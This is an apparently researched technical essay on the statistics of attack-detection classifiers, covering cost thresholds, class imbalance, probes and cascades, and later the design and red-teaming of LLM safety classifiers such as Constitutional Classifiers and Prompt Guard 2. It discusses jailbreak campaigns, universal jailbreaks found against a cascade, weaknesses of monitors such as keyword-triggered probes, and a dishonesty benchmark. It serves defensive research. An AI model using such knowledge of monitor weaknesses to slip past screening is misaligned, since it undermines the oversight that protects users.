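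η > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1/2 and the best rule is the Bayes classifier. If a miss costs as much as nine false alarms, the threshold is 0.1.

In the invented service with 10,000 inputs, a threshold of 0.1 means flagging kind B (η = 0.267) as well as kind C (η = 1). This catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 110 benign inputs. Each of the 10 missed attacks counts as 9 false alarms, so the total cost is 10 × 9 + 110 = 200. Flagging only C costs 450, and flagging nothing costs 900. Flagging both kinds therefore has the lowest cost of the three, although its error rate is higher than that of flagging nothing.

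An operator often doesn't need to know the costs precisely. Flagging kind B is worthwhile once a miss is more than 2.75 times as costly as a false alarm, while flagging the ordinary traffic in kind A is worthwhile only once it is 979 times as costly. Every ratio between those two values leads to the same decisions.

The threshold applies to each input separately, not to the average over everything flagged. In the example, 45% of all flagged inputs are attacks, but only 27% of those in kind B are. If an operator flagged more kinds until the average fell to 10%, many of the flagged inputs would be better let through.

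### Training for a particular cost ratio

Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extends the theory of Bartlett and colleagues to unequal costs. He scales the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes the threshold on η simply c. The quantity to minimise is then

cost-weighted error = (1 − c) × π × (false negative rate) + c × (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

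The simplest surrogate multiplies an ordinary loss φ by the same costs. At an input with score s, the expected weighted loss is

(1 − c) η φ(s) + c (1 − η) φ(−s)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected loss at an input whose probability of being an attack is

η′ = (1 − c)η / ((1 − c)η + c(1 − η))

Since η′ exceeds 1/2 exactly when η exceeds c, training with the weighted loss and keeping the usual threshold gives the right decisions for the chosen costs. With c = 0.1, the probability for kind B rises from 0.267 to 0.77, so the classifier flags kind B. Scott proves that this works for every classification-calibrated loss.

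His regret bound has the same form as the earlier theorem:

ψ_c(excess cost-weighted error) ≤ excess weighted loss

The proof follows the same steps, with |η − c| as the cost of a wrong decision at an input. For the weighted hinge loss, the excess cost is at most the excess loss. For the weighted logistic loss with c below 1/2, the excess cost is at most √(2(1 − c) × excess loss in nats), by the earlier calculation.

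Scott also gives a test for convex losses that treat the two labels differently. At a score of zero, the loss on attacks must slope downwards, the loss on benign inputs must slope upwards, and c times the first slope plus (1 − c) times the second must equal zero. The unweighted logistic loss has slopes of −1/2 and 1/2, so it passes only for c = 1/2. Some developers instead rescale the margin for one class, using φ(s) for attacks and βφ(−γs) for benign inputs before applying the cost weights. The resulting loss passes only if β = 1/γ, a condition that earlier work on such losses had not examined.

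Many developers choose weights from class frequencies instead of costs, usually by weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. With unlimited data, this optimises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. It is also equivalent to treating one miss as being as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the prevalence of attacks. That is 99 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, and 99,999 at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The resulting classifier flags every input that is more likely than average to be an attack. Scott points out that weights that perform well on unbalanced data need not match the costs the operator cares about.

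### One probability for every cost ratio

A classifier trained with a cost-weighted loss suits one cost ratio, whereas one that estimates η accurately can be used at any ratio by moving the threshold. The following table shows the results of using the cost-based threshold with the four classifiers compared earlier on the 10,000-input service, with costs again measured in false alarms.

| Classifier | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 9 |
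|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cannot tell B from C | 100 | 130 | 200 |
| Reports the prevalence | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| Timid | 50 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The timid classifier assigns ordinary traffic an attack probability of 0.4, so it flags every input once the threshold falls to 1/3. When a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the classifier that cannot tell B from C does as well as one that uses the true probabilities, because the right decision is then to flag both kinds.

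Reid and Williamson explain why training with a proper loss prepares a classifier for many cost ratios at once. Every proper loss that is zero for a perfect prediction is a weighted mixture of cost-weighted errors:

loss(y, q) = ∫ cost_c(y, q) w(c) dc

Here q is the reported probability, cost_c is the cost of the decision that q leads to at threshold c, and w(c) is the weight that the loss gives to that threshold. For cross-entropy, w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). If the input is an attack, the classifier misses it at every threshold above q, and each miss has cost 1 − c. The weighted cost is then 1/c, and its integral from q to 1 is −ln q, which is the cross-entropy for an attack.

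The 0-1 loss puts all its weight on the threshold c = 1/2, while the squared loss weights all thresholds equally. Cross-entropy gives c = 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as c = 1/2, so it heavily penalises inaccurate probabilities in the low range that matters when missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm.

A single bound covers every cost ratio. A decision at threshold c can be wrong only if c lies between η and q, so it costs at most |η − q|. Combining this with the earlier limit on (η − q)² in terms of the KL divergence gives

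excess cost-weighted error ≤ √(excess cross-entropy/2)

for every c. Like the bound on excess error, it is too loose to certify a classifier for very rare attacks.

### Focal loss

Researchers introduced the focal loss for object detection, where easy background examples vastly outnumber the objects. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

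With γ = 0, focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. With γ = 2, it divides the cross-entropy loss by 10,000 for a benign input that the classifier already assigns a 99% probability of being benign, so training concentrates on harder examples.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ, so the classifier that minimizes its expected value makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier at a threshold of 1/2. But the loss is not strictly proper when γ is above zero. With two classes, the reported probability that minimizes the expected loss is always closer to 1/2 than the true probability, unless the true probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

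This is a serious problem for cost-based thresholds. With γ = 2, an ideally trained classifier reports 10% for an input whose true probability of being an attack is about 0.26%. An operator who set the threshold at 0.1, believing a miss to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, would in effect treat it as about 380 times as bad.

The distortion can be undone exactly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive

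η/(1 − η) = g(q)/g(1 − q), with g(v) = v / ((1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v)

For γ = 2, a true threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a reported probability of about 0.31. The formula assumes that training reached the ideal classifier. Applying the formula greatly improved the probabilities on photographs of house numbers, but made some networks' probabilities worse on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that large networks trained on limited data are overconfident, and that the focal loss partly cancels this overconfidence. In their additional tests, the uncorrected focal loss gave worse probabilities than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets.

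### Discarding benign examples

With millions of benign examples and few attacks, a developer may keep every attack and only a random share ρ of the benign examples. This makes training cheaper, but it multiplies the odds of an attack at every input by 1/ρ. A classifier that learns the new probabilities correctly therefore needs a correction:

true log-odds = reported log-odds − ln(1/ρ)

Balancing a dataset with a prevalence of 1% means keeping one of every 99 benign examples, so the correction is ln 99, or about 4.6. A reported probability of 90% then means a true probability of 8.3%. Kind B would score 97% on the balanced data, and the threshold of 0.1 would become 0.92. Weighting each attack 99 times as heavily, instead of discarding benign examples, requires the same correction. The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it matters only when someone reads them as probabilities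 or derives a threshold from costs.

Discarding data can also make the classifier less accurate. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) analyses this loss of accuracy as events become rarer and the dataset grows. It shows that the variance of the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of positives, not the total number of examples. Ten million inputs with 100 attacks are therefore much less informative than they look.

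Most of the benign examples can therefore be dropped. When the features only weakly predict the label, Wang's formula implies that keeping k benign examples per attack multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/k. Balancing the classes (k = 1) doubles the variance, while keeping ten benign examples per attack adds only 10%. Wang also finds that, on the reduced data, training without weights and then correcting the log-odds is at least as accurate as weighting the remaining benign examples to restore the original ratio. Randomly duplicating the attacks takes more computation and can increase the variance.

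*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the results to smooth nonlinear models, including neural networks. The method keeps benign examples with higher probability if a preliminary model gives them a higher attack score, and it corrects each example's log-odds during training using its sampling rate. The paper applies the method to more than 300 billion records of whether users clicked on items shown to them.

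Both analyses assume that no feature makes the rare event likely. In Wang's example, phoning while driving raises the risk of an accident but doesn't make one probable. Attack detection can violate this assumption, since an input that copies a jailbreak template word for word is almost certainly an attack. The log-odds correction still holds because it follows from Bayes' rule alone, but the variance results may not.

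### When class weights stop working

Weighting the loss changes the ideal classifier, but it may not change the one that training produces. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to separate photographs of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the network early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of test images it classified as dogs. The same happened when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

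The implicit bias of gradient descent suggests why. For an example with a large margin, a weight of 99 has the same effect on the logistic loss as reducing the margin by 4.6. When a classifier can fit every training label, the margins grow without limit during training, so this fixed shift matters less and less. A linear classifier therefore approaches the same maximum-margin separator whatever the weights are.

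Penalising large weights in the network prevents this unlimited growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the class weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With the penalty, however, the effect of the class weights depends on how strong the penalty is, so a weight of 99 no longer has a fixed meaning in terms of costs.

Early stopping is another way to preserve the effect of weighting the loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes a small network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but didn't separate the two rare ones until step 183. With the weighted loss, it was learning all the distinctions at similar rates by step 70. In the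 paper's simplified mathematical model, weighting speeds up learning of the rare distinctions but doesn't change the end point. With two classes, that model has only one distinction to learn, so it is more relevant to a classifier that sorts attacks into types than to one that only separates attacks from benign inputs.

For a linear probe with more training examples than features, weights can have a lasting effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the retraining of a network's last layer, which is much the same problem. They assume normally distributed features and the squared loss, and look for the weight that gives both classes the same error rate. With r = (1 − π)/π as the ratio of common to rare examples and δ as the number of features per training example, the answer is

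weight on the rare class = r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

With a prevalence of 20% and five examples per feature, the weight should be 7, although the class ratio is only 4. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalise the error rates. Equalising them therefore requires more than half as many attacks as features, so a probe that reads 4,096 activations would need over 2,048 attacks. In the theory, weighting also works better than discarding common examples until the classes are balanced. Experiments on photographs confirmed that smaller training sets need larger weights.

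*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor, 2025) analyses alternatives to weighting that alter the scores inside the loss, for models flexible enough to bring the training loss to zero. Logit adjustment shifts each class's score according to its frequency, and class-dependent temperature rescales it. A shift behaves like a weight once the margins are large, so its effect should also fade if training continues indefinitely. Rescaling changes the relative sizes of the margins, and its effect doesn't fade in this way.

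### Capping the false positive rate

An operator may find it hard to quantify the harm of a missed attack but easy to decide what share of benign users it is willing to disturb. Neyman–Pearson classification caps the false positive rate at that share and minimises the false negative rate subject to the cap.

The best rule flags inputs in descending order of η until it reaches the cap. In the 10,000-input example, a cap of 1% allows 99 false alarms. Flagging all of kind C causes none, but flagging all of kind B would cause 110. The best rule therefore flags C and a randomly chosen 90% of B, which catches 86 attacks on average. Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate depends on the prevalence, so the rule stays optimal for this cap if attacks become rarer, although a smaller share of the flagged inputs will be attacks.

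A developer has to set the threshold from a finite sample, and simply flagging the top 1% of held-out benign inputs would break the cap about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a method that works with any classifier that produces scores. It sorts the scores of n benign examples not used in training and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest. If the cap is a, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds it is at most

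Σ C(n, j) (1 − a)^j a^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

The method picks the smallest k for which this is below a chosen tolerance. With 10,000 benign examples, a cap of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold flags only 83 of the examples, or 0.83%, because the guarantee requires a margin below the cap.

Very low caps require a lot of benign data. According to *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019), a suitable threshold exists only if n is at least ln(tolerance)/ln(1 − a). At a tolerance of 5%, this requires 59 benign examples for a cap of 5%, 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%, and about 300,000 for a cap of 1 in 100,000. Benign traffic is usually plentiful, so these numbers are easier to reach than they would be for attacks. The guarantee assumes that future benign inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

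The cap also puts no limit on missed attacks. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, that the uncapped error can be large. It proposes letting the classifier leave some inputs undecided so that both error rates are low among the inputs it does decide. A screening service would then need a person or another system to handle the undecided inputs.

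### Metrics that combine the two kinds of mistake

Some developers judge classifiers by a ratio of counts instead of a cost. A common one is the F1 score, which ignores benign inputs that the classifier correctly lets through:

F1 = 2 × (attacks caught) / (2 × (attacks caught) + (benign inputs flagged) + (attacks missed))

In the example, flagging only C scores 0.67, flagging B and C scores 0.60, and flagging nothing scores zero.

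The usual approach is to estimate η and then search for the threshold that maximizes the metric. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) justifies this by showing that the shortfall in the metric is at most a constant times the excess cost-weighted error for some cost ratio, and that the surrogate's excess loss bounds this excess error at the right threshold.

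Mao and colleagues object that this argument relies on the best classifier over all functions. With a restricted family, the best linear classifier for a metric can point in a very different direction from the one that ordinary training produces, and changing the threshold cannot correct that. They instead turn the metric, a ratio A/B to be minimised, into a cost-sensitive problem. If λ is the lowest possible value of the ratio in the family, a classifier achieves λ exactly when it minimises A − λB.

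For F1 in the example, the lowest value of 1 − F1 is 1/3. Substituting this value gives a rule that flags inputs with η above 1/3, as if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm. The F1 score therefore implies a cost ratio that depends on how well the best classifier can do. An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should not choose a threshold by F1. Mao and colleagues give surrogate losses for these problems with H-consistency bounds, and their algorithms did better than earlier methods in experiments. Because λ is unknown in advance, training has to find both λ and the classifier.

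### Probes trained on a handful of positives

A developer who has found only a few examples of a new attack must decide how many benign examples to train with. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this choice in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), using two tasks that are easier to study than rare attacks. To detect spam, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9b as it read emails. To detect dishonesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B and the MASK benchmark, in which pressure in the prompt leads a model to contradict the answer it gave when asked neutrally.

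They trained each probe either on equal numbers of positives and negatives or on the same positives with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They repeated the training with ten random splits and tested on balanced sets. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. They also measured recall, the share of positives caught, at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the average change from using many negatives, with recall in percentage points. The last row shows results for the email probes on text messages.

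| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonesty | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

With ten positives or fewer, extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. This fits Wang's analysis that balancing the classes throws away useful information, although his theory assumes many positives. The lower recall on text messages suggests a risk for attack detection, where the next attack may look different from the few the developer has seen.

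The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. Ten or twenty times as many positives gave worse results, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The averages for extra negatives and for generated spam cover only the five best of 13 probe types, and a developer with three positives could not reliably pick those five in advance. The researchers also removed emails that Gemma misjudged when asked whether they were spam, so the probes handled only emails that the model could already classify correctly. A false positive rate of 1% is also high for rare attacks. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, even a probe that caught every attack would raise about 1,000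 false alarms for each real attack.

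## Training classifiers that screen language model conversations

Developers of screening classifiers seldom have enough real attacks to train on, so they make their own. This gives them plenty of positive examples, but the training data no longer follow the distribution of real traffic.

### Where the attack examples come from

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of rules that names forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In the chemical weapons example, the rules forbid purifying restricted chemicals and permit explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category and answers to them. Anthropic also translates and paraphrases these texts, combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and uses another model to invent new attacks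 from descriptions of old ones. If a new threat appears, the developer edits the rules and generates new data.

The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably extract detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They paid outsiders to look for one. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a prototype, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

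If a classifier trained this way has low cross-entropy on held-out synthetic examples, the bounds from earlier sections apply to its error rate on synthetic examples, but not to its error rate on real attacks, which people write for their own reasons and in proportions the developer doesn't control. Red-teaming partly addresses this problem because its attacks come from people who are trying to succeed.

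### Benign examples and labels

Benign examples have to include harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If every attack in the training set mentions toxic chemicals and every benign prompt is about recipes or homework, a classifier can reach a low loss just by recognising chemistry. The list of permitted categories helps because the model also uses it to write harmless questions about the same subjects. Sharma and colleagues call the list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. They also add ordinary harmless queries that they collected from contractors rather than users.

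The class proportions in the training data are artificial too. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons. If one input in 100,000 is an attack in real traffic, the log-odds that such a classifier outputs are too high by about 11.5. Anthropic's researchers avoid this problem by choosing the threshold according to the share of benign conversations it flags. A common target is to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

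In synthetic data, the label records which instruction produced the text, so a prompt written for a forbidden category counts as an attack. The function η is then the probability that a given text came from a forbidden instruction, not the probability that a person sending it means harm. A language model asked for clear examples of each kind will probably write few ambiguous prompts like the neutral question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The Bayes error of the synthetic data may therefore be far lower than that of real traffic.

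Meta chose a narrower label for Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small open classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Whether a prompt does this is usually clear from its text, so η should be close to 0 or 1 for most prompts. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta found this category too broad to be useful. The narrower definition leaves out harmful requests that don't try to override earlier instructions, so an operator needs another safeguard for those.

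Labels can also come from another classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced a probe's yes-or-no training labels with probabilities from a larger fine-tuned model. Cross-entropy against these soft labels is lowest when the probe outputs their average for each input, so an ideal probe would copy the larger model's predictions, including its mistakes. In practice, the two kinds of label gave similar results.

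### A fine-tuned model or a probe

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models as classifiers. Their input classifier receives the prompt inside a template that describes the task, and the next word it predicts is the classification. This is accurate but takes a lot of compute, because a second language model has to process all the text.

A probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

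In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of reusing the protected model. They measured detection as the share of attacks caught, averaged over logarithmically spaced false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

- A probe on the average activation over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the protected model. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average.
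- A probe that scores each token and takes the highest running average performed between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9%.
- Retraining only the last layer of the protected model worked about as well as a separate classifier costing 25%.

The study also compared how well the classifiers detected attacks with their cross-entropy loss on the last 100 batches of training data, about 3,200 prompts that they had not yet seen. The partially retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that detected attacks equally well. Their losses resembled those of much smaller classifiers, which were far worse at detecting attacks. A developer who picked the classifier with the lowest validation loss could have rejected a better detector.

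The researchers suggest that a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar attacks. This is plausible, but the loss was measured on synthetic data like the training set, while the detection score was measured on other data that include real red-teaming attempts. The loss also depends on the exact probabilities, so badly scaled probabilities alone can make it high, as with the timid classifier. The detection score depends only on how the classifier ranks inputs. Measuring cross-entropy on the test attacks, after adjusting the scale of the scores, would help distinguish better generalisation from the effect of badly scaled probabilities.

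### Scoring a conversation before it ends

The original Constitutional Classifiers judged the prompt and the response separately, and further testing found attacks that neither classifier caught. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the response as the model writes it, so it can stop a response partway through.

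Each training conversation has one label, y, which is +1 if the conversation contains harmful content anywhere and −1 otherwise, but the classifier must produce a score at every token. The 2025 system summed the cross-entropy over all tokens, using the conversation's label for each one. During training, it gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score up to that token, because a service cannot take back a decision to stop.

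The new probe handles it differently. It first computes a score s_t at each token t, as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and then averages the last M scores:

s̄_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−M+1)) / M

With M = 16, one token with a freakishly high score has limited influence. The loss for the conversation is a weighted average of the cross-entropies at its positions:

loss = Σ u_t ln(1 + e^(−y s̄_t)), with u_t = e^(s̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(s̄_r/τ)

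Both sums run over all positions from M to the end. The weights u_t add up to 1 and are largest where the score is highest. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate there. As τ approaches zero, only the highest score counts, and when τ is very large, all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1. In operation, they replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

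Suppose the probe gives the harmless opening of a harmful conversation an averaged score of −3 and the harmful part a score of 3. These scores are sensible, but every position is labeled +1, so ordinary cross-entropy penalizes every position in the opening as misclassified.

| Positions scored −3 | Positions scored 3 | Unweighted average loss (nats) | Weighted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.78 | 0.12 |
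| 20,000 | 16 | 3.05 | 2.32 |

In the first conversation, the weighting removes almost all of the penalty. In the second, each harmful position has 403 times the weight of a harmless one, but there are 1,250 times as many harmless positions, so they still dominate the loss. A lower temperature would help with long conversations like this one.

### One opening with two endings

The paper justifies the weighting with two conversations that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the reported probability towards 0.5 throughout the opening, and the researchers consider this wrong because the opening is harmless.

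If the two conversations are equally common, half of all conversations with this opening end up harmful, so 0.5 is the correct probability and a proper loss should lead the probe to report it. The figure looks alarming mainly because the training data contain so many attacks. If only one conversation in 100,000 with this opening turned harmful, the correct probability would be 0.00001. A score of 0.5 need not cause false alarms either. If the opening is common in benign conversations, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of those conversations must be above 0.5.

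The ideal scores are different under the weighted loss. Suppose the probe scores the opening at −K, the harmful ending at K and the harmless ending at −K. As K grows, the loss on both conversations approaches zero, because the opening loses its weight in the harmful conversation and is scored correctly in the harmless one. Any fixed probability above zero for the opening would leave some loss on the harmless conversation. Even if 99% of conversations with this opening turn harmful, the weighted loss is still lowest when the reported probability for the opening approaches zero. The weighted loss is therefore not a proper loss for the original label.

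The probe learns to predict something closer to whether harm has appeared yet. That is a reasonable target if the operator can stop a response at any moment, and this is the better argument for the weighting. A developer could instead label every position by whether harm had appeared and train with ordinary cross-entropy, which would be a proper loss for that target. However, such labels are expensive, and with the weighted loss the probe can learn where the harm occurs from a single label per conversation.

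After this change, several guarantees from earlier sections no longer hold. One is that every mistake incurs a loss of at least one bit, or 0.693 nats. Suppose the system flags a conversation when any averaged score is above zero. The guarantee still holds for missed attacks, because every score is at or below zero, so the loss is at least one bit at every position and therefore in the weighted average. But a false alarm on a benign conversation with 999 positions at −5 and one just above zero incurs a loss of only 0.095 nats. The loss therefore penalises marginal false positives lightly, though the paper is right that it severely penalises confident ones, since a single position at 8 would give a loss of about 8 nats.

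The weighted loss is also not convex, even for a linear probe. In a harmful conversation with two positions that score 3 and 0.5, the loss is 0.081 nats. It falls to 0.049 if the second score rises to 3, and approaches the same value if the second score falls far below zero. Gradient descent can therefore move the second score in either direction, depending on where it starts. Because the scores don't estimate the probability of the conversation's label, an operator can't derive a threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

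### What the experiments on the loss found

The evidence for the weighted loss is therefore experimental. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which red-teamers had sought harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the training data. At its threshold, each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat.

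The probe missed the most attacks when it used neither averaging nor weighting. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the 2025 method of using the highest score so far, with or without the gradual transition. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, while much longer windows and no averaging did worse. A probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

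This probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and beat another classifier about a third the size. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to evade it.

### The two-stage cascade

The finished system uses the probe as a first stage. It reads every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For these, the final score is

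0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gives the compute used by such a cascade as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of benign traffic escalated. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the second classifier, which uses more compute, ran on roughly one conversation in 18. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, about 1% of what the probe escalated.

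The cascade blocks an escalated conversation only if the combined score is also high, so many false alarms from the probe are tolerable. Missed attacks matter more because they never reach the second stage, so the cascade can't catch a larger share of attacks than the probe escalates.

Combining the scores works because the two classifiers make different mistakes. In the red-teaming data, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked conversations less similarly than two fine-tuned classifiers did. If two classifiers' scores were independent given the true label, then by Bayes' rule their combined log-odds would be the sum of their separate log-odds plus a constant. An average with nearly equal weights ranks conversations in nearly the same order as that sum. The researchers chose the best weights for their comparison using the test set, which usually makes results look better than they are,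 but equal weights did almost as well.

According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both screen conversations in two stages. OpenAI's first stage identifies a conversation's topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreaks.

### How the systems compared under red-teaming

Paid red-teamers attacked four systems in turn. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the researchers' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

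| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

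The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the single-exchange classifier, although part of the reduction comes from newer models and better engineering.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. The final system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest one's, but that rate is based on one vulnerability. If the two systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities occurred independently, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, but the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments between the campaigns.

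Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack elicited answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The bounty programme had also found no jailbreak that elicited fully detailed answers to every question under the earlier cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists.

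The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which probably overstates the improvement. The older figure came from different traffic and rules, and the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, at most 2% of the conversations it refuses are attacks.

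### Probes that react to keywords

Researchers and people who want to cause harm use many of the same words when they discuss dangerous pathogens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026, with Anthropic co-authors) argues that the softmax-weighted loss encourages probes to react to such words, because it concentrates training on the highest-scoring positions, which are often technical terms. In one of the paper's examples, the probe flags a request from a novelist who wants help naming a fictional disease and mentions Ebola as inspiration.

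The researchers note that false positives persisted even though the training data for Constitutional Classifiers++ already included many benign conversations about these subjects, so they change the loss. Their method takes the eight 16-token windows with the highest average scores, averages those eight values into one score for the conversation, and applies cross-entropy to that score. For benign conversations only, it adds a penalty when scores vary a lot between windows, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, perhaps because real evidence of harm can be scattered.

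Without the penalty, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one score per conversation. It is therefore a proper loss for the conversation's label, unlike the softmax-weighted loss, and it still lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score.

The researchers tested the method on open models, using the same kind of detection measure as the 2025 study. The results with Llama-3.1-8B on biological conversations are below.

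| Training method | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 82.4% |

The probe has about 262,000 parameters, while the fine-tuned classifier has 90 million trainable ones. On chemical conversations, the gain over the softmax-weighted loss was smaller, from 78.9% to 81.7%, and results varied by one to three points between runs. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations, the fine-tuned classifier was clearly better than the probe, at 74.0% compared with 66.5%.

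He and colleagues' explanation for the gain, that several windows must jointly support a decision to flag, seems incomplete. Neighbouring windows overlap in 15 of their 16 tokens, so one token with an extreme score raises 16 windows equally and can fill all eight places by itself. Choosing windows that don't overlap would test whether the gain comes from spreading the evidence.

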